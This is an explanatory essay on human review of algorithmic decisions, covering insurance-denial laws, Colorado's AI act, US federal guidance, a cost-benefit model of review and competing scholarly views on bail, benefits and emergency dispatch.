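These laws apply the same rule at the highest and lowest stakes, requiring a clinician for a refusal of cancer surgery and for a refusal of a vitamin test. They don't set how long the clinician must spend. Suppose software approves 6,000 of 10,000 requests and leaves 4,000 for clinicians. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 1,000 hours. An insurer that pays for only 250 hours must either cut each review to less than four minutes or make patients wait four times as long. California's duty to consider the patient's individual circumstances would make it very hard to defend signing refusals in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did. To prove that doctors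 had done this, a regulator would need the logs showing which files they opened.

The phrase "medical necessity" also limits which refusals need human review. An insurer isn't making a medical judgement when it refuses a request because a form is missing or because the policy excludes the treatment. Software may therefore still be able to make these refusals, although the result for the patient is the same as a refusal on medical grounds.

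State insurance regulators enforce these rules. In California, these are the Department of Managed Health Care and the Department of Insurance. Neither can enforce them against Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 would not have protected Gene Lokken, although federal rules require a suitable clinician to review refusals like his. State laws also generally don't apply to employers' self-funded plans, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their job.

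The approach is harder to transfer to fields where the harmful decision isn't a refusal. For example, a hospital that fails to flag a patient with sepsis hasn't denied the patient anything. A rule that only a doctor may withhold an alert would require doctors to look at every patient the software didn't flag, so it would save them no work.

### Colorado's review on request

Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions. Its 2024 act would have let people appeal an adverse decision and have a human review it "if technically feasible". The state postponed the act, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new law still lets people request human review of an adverse decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

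Technical feasibility is an easy test to meet, since an organisation can nearly always find someone to read a file. Commercial reasonableness depends on what the review costs and what that cost is compared with. Suppose a review costs an insurer $100. That looks excessive for a customer who pays $20 a month, but trivial if the insurer has just refused a $300,000 claim for a burnt house. Comparing the cost with the claim would mean more review when the stakes are higher. But if the cost is compared with the premium, a poor customer with a cheap policy could have no right to review even when losing the claim would ruin them. A small firm might also argue that it can't afford reviews that a large one could. The attorney general, who enforces the law, and the courts will have to choose between these interpretations.

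Review on request lets an organisation spend more time on each case and hear from someone who knows what is wrong in the file. But only people who ask get a review. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them request a review, and careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors in those cases. They would correct 80 refusals. Hurried reviewers who looked at every refusal and caught only 30% of the errors would correct 300. Review on request would correct more only if over 37.5% of the wrongly refused people asked for it.

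Because the review comes after the decision, the loss may begin before anyone reviews the case. For example, a landlord can let a flat to another tenant while the rejected applicant is asking for a review.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This applies whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the category by having a person sign off, as organisations can try to do under the GDPR. The memorandum presumes that many uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, deciding on federal benefits and allocating care under public insurance.

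For these uses, an agency must test the system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. Human oversight must be suitable for the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. Affected people must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. A 2024 memorandum had also required agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable, but the 2025 version dropped this requirement.

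All high-impact uses must meet the same minimum requirements. Denying a disabled person income and holding someone in a cell both require "suitable" oversight, and the agency decides what is suitable. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, for instance if meeting it would make the agency less safe or seriously obstruct its work, but must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary.

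That office and the agencies themselves enforce the memorandum. It gives individuals no right to sue, although someone who loses a benefit can still rely on the constitutional right to due process. It also binds only federal agencies, so it would not have stopped Michigan's unemployment agency or Fargo's police from acting as they did.

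## Should review grow stronger as the stakes rise?

Canada requires a human decision once a system's impact score is high enough, and the EU's AI Act asks for oversight in proportion to the risks. Both rules reflect the idea that someone should check a decision more carefully when a person could lose more. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Graver errors justify more effort to prevent them.
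2. Human review prevents errors.
3. Stronger review prevents more errors.
4. No other safeguard prevents more errors at the same cost.

If all four are true, organisations should strengthen review as the stakes rise.

### Testing the premises

Few people would dispute that more serious errors justify more effort to prevent them, but that alone isn't a reason to choose human review. The effort could instead go into better data, a later launch or doing without the software.

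Whether review prevents errors depends on who does it and what they can see. Call workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low because they could read the original records, while detectives who compared two similar faces confirmed the software's mistakes. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns policymakers not to confuse "human presence with human judgment".

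Review can also add errors. An essay in the online magazine Psyche gives a hypothetical case in which most of the people who challenge an algorithm's exam grades are wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students get a wrong grade, ten of them appeal and eight win. If 40 students with correct low grades also appeal and 20 win, the number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 62. The essay recommends reviewing the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases.

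Stronger review helps only if it improves the part that was failing. Spending an extra hour on the same two photographs, for example, achieves little. More practice with the software may not help either. Spatola found that people came to rely more on tools that gave them direct answers, and that this made them worse at noticing even obvious errors later. Stronger review also takes longer, and under Medicare's WISeR pilot some patients in pain waited weeks for approval.

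The weakest premise is that no other safeguard does better. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, gets 1,000 wrong, and has £500,000 to spend. It could spend £50 reviewing each case. If reviewers catch 30% of the errors and overturn 5% of the correct decisions, they fix 300 errors and create 450. If the agency instead spent the money repairing a faulty data feed that causes half the errors, it would fix 500 and create none.

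In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) says he has seen few attempts to measure what human involvement in algorithmic decisions costs. Without that figure, an agency can't know whether review is the best use of its money.

### What a review is worth

A simple model shows when the argument works. As before, e is the software's error rate and c the reviewer's catch rate. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision. The reviewer also spoils a share i of the correct outputs by overturning them, and each of these mistakes causes a loss of S. Finally, k is the cost of the review itself, including any harm from delay. Review pays when

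e × c × L > (1 − e) × i × S + k

The left side is the average loss that review prevents per case, and the right side is the average cost of review. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer catches 30% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct outputs, S is £1,000 and k is £50. The right side is then £45 + £50 = £95. Review prevents an average loss of £30 if a wrong decision costs someone £1,000, and £1,500 if it costs £50,000. It is worth doing when a wrong decision costs more than about £3,170.

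If the reviewer catches nothing, c is zero and review never pays, whatever the stakes.

The same model can compare weaker and stronger review. Suppose a careful review costs £400 instead of £50, but catches 70% of errors and wrongly changes only 3% of correct outputs. The table shows the average net benefit per case.

| Loss from a wrong decision | Quick review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | −£65 | −£357 |
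| £5,000 | +£55 | −£77 |
| £50,000 | +£1,405 | +£3,073 |

Skipping review is best when a wrong decision costs £1,000, quick review is best at £5,000, and careful review is best at £50,000. Careful review becomes better than quick review at £8,300. This pattern fits the argument, but only because the extra money buys a much higher catch rate. If an agency instead spends £100 on a second signature that raises the catch rate from 30% to 31%, the signature is worth the money only when a wrong decision costs more than £100,000.

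The example also keeps S at £1,000 while L grows. That can be reasonable for benefits, where clearing a fraudulent claimant loses the agency some money but an honest family wrongly cut off may lose its home. It is unreasonable for bail, where a judge who overturns a correct recommendation may jail a harmless person or release a dangerous one. If S and L were both £50,000, quick review would prevent £1,500 of loss per case and cause £2,250, before counting the reviewer's time. At these rates, review does net harm whenever S is more than two-thirds of L, and the harm grows if both losses rise in proportion.

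An agency can use the model to identify which facts it would need before claiming that more review protects people, even when the losses, such as a month in jail, are hard to value in money.

### Justifying the system first

Green, who reviewed the 41 oversight policies, would have most of the scrutiny happen before an agency adopts an algorithm. He calls this institutional oversight. For decisions with high enough stakes, the agency would have to write a report justifying the algorithm, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it.

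In the report, the agency would first rule out uses that no safeguard can make acceptable. Green includes police facial recognition and predictive policing among these because he thinks they would be unjust even if accurate. For other uses, the agency would assess how much the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Discretion matters most when goals conflict and cases are hard to classify in advance. Trustworthiness requires open, rigorous testing, with a higher standard when an error would do more harm.

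| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | Mostly or only people decide |

Where the table says "mostly or only people", Green would add the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps the people making the decisions. Developers would first test in a laboratory how members of the public use it, then test how the real officials use it. The agency would also keep monitoring its staff after the launch. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions about whether a predictive task is legitimate, which could help the agency write the report.

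The approval stage has precedents. Since 2018, departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the city council's consent before using surveillance technology. American federal agencies already have to publish proposed regulations and respond to public comments, and Green would extend that duty to algorithms.

Under this scheme, higher stakes require better proof that the system works, whereas under the argument from stakes they require more of the reviewer. Green thinks relying on the reviewer can hide a contradiction. When Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed COMPAS scores at sentencing, it upheld one man's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. But the scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences.

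Approval depends on the quality of the report behind it. Australia's Cabinet approved the package containing Robodebt after reading a proposal that didn't mention income averaging. Approval also can't catch faults that appear later, such as the database fault in Allegheny County or a claimant's mistyped salary. Green doesn't want to abolish case review, but he leaves open how much of it an approved system needs. His proposal covers only government algorithms, so it wouldn't apply to a private insurer.

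### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang and colleagues object to a narrower group of systems, those that use machine learning to predict what will happen to an individual and then base a decision on the prediction. They call this predictive optimization. The term covers COMPAS but not Robodebt, which applied a fixed rule.

Wang and colleagues list seven flaws in algorithmic risk assessment, including poor proxies, unequal errors between groups and people gaming the system. They examined eight real systems and found at least partial or circumstantial evidence of every flaw in every system. One flaw is that training data may come from places unlike the one that uses the tool. They report that in some areas that use the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data, so courts there detained too many people.

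Another flaw that Wang and colleagues describe is the cost of letting people contest predictions. To contest one, a person needs an explanation, access to the data and someone who can correct a mistake. They argue that providing all this would cancel much of the saving for which the organisation bought the software. On this view, strong review of a predictive system may be possible, but an organisation that paid for it would have less reason to automate.

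They also argue that an accurate prediction often isn't enough to decide what to do. They are answering a paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which compares some policy decisions to carrying an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, so a good forecast is all you need. The paper applies this to hip and knee replacements, which do little good for a patient who dies within months. If the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk gave their places to healthier patients, 10,512 futile operations wouldn't happen, but 38,533 people who would have survived would have to wait, almost four for each operation avoided. The prediction also can't show how much each patient would benefit or what risk they would accept.

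Wang and colleagues hold algorithmic decisions to a higher standard when the consequences are more severe, when the person has no alternative, as in court, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. They have little objection to a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday and sending them an advert. For serious decisions, they suggest simple public categories or a lottery among everyone who qualifies. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, American states offered vaccines to groups such as health workers and older people. Anyone could understand the rule and argue about it, which would have been much harder with an individual risk score.

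This view's main difficulty is that people who predict without software have many of the same flaws. A judge deciding on bail also relies on arrest records and can't know what the defendant will do. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm, and that a lottery may not suit bail. They mostly compare predictive systems with what developers promise, so their evidence doesn't show that judges alone would do better.

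Some programmes that use data to target help have also worked. Liu and colleagues, who include all four critics, cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. Much of the gain may come from the advising itself. A student flagged by mistake only gets an unnecessary meeting.

The critics have softened their position in places. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate," while in the 2024 abstract they say that it fails on its own terms. Narayanan now thinks predictive tools should, for the time being, support human decision-makers instead of replacing them.

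### The case for trusting the algorithm

The opposite view is that people make serious decisions badly, so adding human judgement can make the outcome worse. Mullainathan describes American criminal justice as inconsistent and often mistaken. Judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones, and the same judge may treat similar cases differently from one day to the next.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and others estimated how much a machine-learning model could improve bail decisions. According to a digest from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, using the model's predictions to jail different people could cut missed court appearances by 24.7% and other crime by 11.1% without changing the number jailed. It could instead cut the number of people in jail before trial by 42% with no change in missed appearances.

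If those estimates are right, insisting on human judgement also harms people, including defendants kept in jail who would have been released under a better forecast. Supporters of this view would therefore spend money on testing and improving the model, and let reviewers overrule it only if their record shows that their changes improve decisions.

The estimates come from a simulation, and results from actual use are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state widely adopted an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. But they warn that such tools are often introduced alongside other reforms, which makes it difficult to isolate the tool's effect.

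Better predictions also don't settle whether jail is justified. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. If they are right, courts using a more accurate model would make better choices about whom to jail, but would still jail people who should be free.

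A court can also trust a prediction without accepting the action recommended with it. In an article from the Minneapolis Fed, the economist Alex Albright distinguishes a prediction, such as a 20% chance that a defendant will miss court, from a recommendation, such as demanding money bail. Albright suggests that a recommendation may change the judge's incentives. For example, a judge who follows official advice may expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

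### The claim that people are owed a human decision

All the views so far judge review at least partly by its results, but some philosophers and lawyers think that a person can be owed a human decision even if a machine would decide just as well. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, as with a life sentence or a refusal to cover life-saving treatment, a moral agent must take responsibility for the decision. Otherwise the decision is an injustice, even if human experts agree that it is correct. In Susienka's view, the person deserves a decision from someone who is also vulnerable and can appreciate what the decision means for that person.

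Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms can't yet handle and might never be able to. They also think humans are often bad at reviewing an algorithm's output. Together, these points favour having a person make the decision from the start rather than check the machine's answer.

The idea of such a right has had official support. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) says that the White House claimed the right in its 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", and that the Chief Justice of the United States came close to claiming it in 2023. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the philosopher John Tasioulas is developing the idea as a new human right.

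A right to a human decision is harder to justify than it first appears. The abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford identifies three possible foundations: human dignity, the wish to be judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values. The speaker thought that a justification was possible, but that the right might give us more than we expected and that other measures might often serve its purpose better. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined several justifications and found each inadequate. According to The Regulatory Review, he would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

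Suppose a defendant can choose between a judge who wrongly jails 15% of harmless people and an algorithm that wrongly jails 5%. A harmless defendant who chose the judge to be treated with respect would triple his chance of being wrongly jailed. Many people would choose the algorithm, and it would be strange to force the judge on them to protect their dignity.

This objection doesn't defeat the right if a person can "own" a decision without making the forecast. A judge could accept the algorithm's estimate of risk, hear the defendant, decide whether that risk justifies jail, and explain the decision in person. But the judge must do more than sign the result. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a refusal hasn't taken moral responsibility for it, even if the refusal is correct, so on this view review must be stronger than many laws require.

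### A flawless algorithm

Suppose an algorithm never makes a mistake. In the model, e is then zero, so review prevents no loss and can only spoil correct decisions and cost money. The argument from stakes therefore gives no reason to review any decision, even a life sentence. Anyone who still wants a judge to pass that sentence must rely on something other than error prevention, such as Susienka's argument.

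Green would still enforce his red lines if the algorithms were flawless, since a face search that never failed would be even more effective for tracking people around a city. Wang and colleagues would ask what the algorithm predicts flawlessly. A perfect forecast of arrests would still reflect where police patrol, and even a perfect forecast of crime would not settle whether the state may jail people for crimes they haven't committed, which Narayanan says is a long-standing debate.

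In practice, nobody could be sure that the algorithm was flawless. If auditors checked 3,000 random decisions and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 people in every million. Even at that rate, and with each error costing £50,000, quick review in the earlier example would cost about £100 per case and prevent only £15 of loss. A larger audit would be a better use of the money, because it could find a fault that affects many people at once.

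### An emergency

Suppose software analyzes emergency calls and flags 1,000 of them as cardiac arrests, 100 of them wrongly. A dispatcher who spends two minutes checking each flag catches 30 of the false alarms and prevents 30 unnecessary ambulance trips. But the check delays help for the 900 people whose hearts have stopped. If even 1 in 50 of them dies because of the delay, that is 18 deaths.

Checking an emergency call before sending an ambulance is clearly wrong, even though the stakes are very high, because k, the harm from review and delay, rises with the stakes. Strong review in this case means sending the ambulance at once, asking questions while it is on its way, and turning it back if the call is a false alarm.

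This works because an ambulance can turn back. A hospital needs a scanner and a doctor ready before the stroke patient arrives, because a clot-dissolving drug can't be withdrawn once given.

Institutional oversight suits emergencies well because the testing and approval happen months earlier, when there is time to argue. Supporters of the algorithm would also let the software act first if tests showed that it was faster and accurate enough. A supporter of the right to a human decision could let software send an ambulance, even though a life is at stake, while insisting that only a person may refuse to send one. Susienka's examples are a punishment and a refusal, which both take something from the person, and sending help does not.

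### A reviewer worse than the machine

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how judges in one American city overrode an algorithm's recommendations. On average, their overrides raised pretrial misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm and releasing the same share of defendants. Giving the typical judge there more power to override would probably have made the results worse.

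The differences between judges suggest a better remedy. The 10% who outperformed the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode it about as often, but they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, becoming much more likely to jail low-risk people.

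Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every reviewer. A court could let judges with a good record override the algorithm freely and restrict the others, or it could train all judges to consider the facts that the best ones use. The court would need to measure each judge's performance over many cases, because even a poor judge will sometimes be right.

Another option is to let reviewers override in one direction only. A benefits officer could clear a flagged claimant but not penalise someone the software had cleared. Her mistakes would cost the agency money without depriving an honest person of their income, which keeps S low even if her judgement is poor. Spain uses the same principle when it lets police officers raise a woman's danger rating but not lower it. A one-way override is less helpful for bail, because wrongly detaining a defendant and wrongly releasing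 a dangerous one can both be disastrous.

The other critics see options besides a bad reviewer and a better machine. Wang and colleagues would look for a different response, such as text reminders for people who miss court. Amnesty International considers a human in the loop an insufficient safeguard for the risk profiling it wants to ban.

### What each view would strengthen and forbid

None of these authors ranks the eight dimensions of review described earlier, but their arguments imply different priorities.

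| View | What it would strengthen first | Where it would forbid the system |
|---|---|---|
| Review scaled to the stakes | The evidence a reviewer sees and the time for each case | Nowhere, since it answers greater danger with more review |
| Green | Competence, with proof before launch that staff can oversee the system | Police face recognition and predictive policing; decisions that need discretion, if the algorithm is untrustworthy |
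| Wang and colleagues | The evidence, with affected people able to see and correct it | Predictions about individuals that the developer can't justify, above all where they impose grave burdens |
| Supporters of the algorithm | Competence, with overrides only for reviewers who improve on the software | Wherever people alone decide better |
| A right to a human decision | Timing and power, with a person deciding before the loss and answering for it | Automated decisions against a person's life or liberty |

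These views differ most on bail. Supporters of the algorithm would let a tested model decide who goes to jail. Wang and colleagues would presume that the court shouldn't use the model, and Green would leave the decision to judges until research showed that the model helped them. Susienka would require a judge to take responsibility for the decision to jail someone, however capable the model was.

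Agreement is easier to reach on decisions to stop someone's benefit. An agency could keep paying until an official has seen the person's evidence, and let that official clear them but not add new penalties. The claimant could then afford to wait for a careful review. The agency would lose some money to people who were committing fraud, but it could estimate that loss from a random sample of cases before deciding how long to keep paying.
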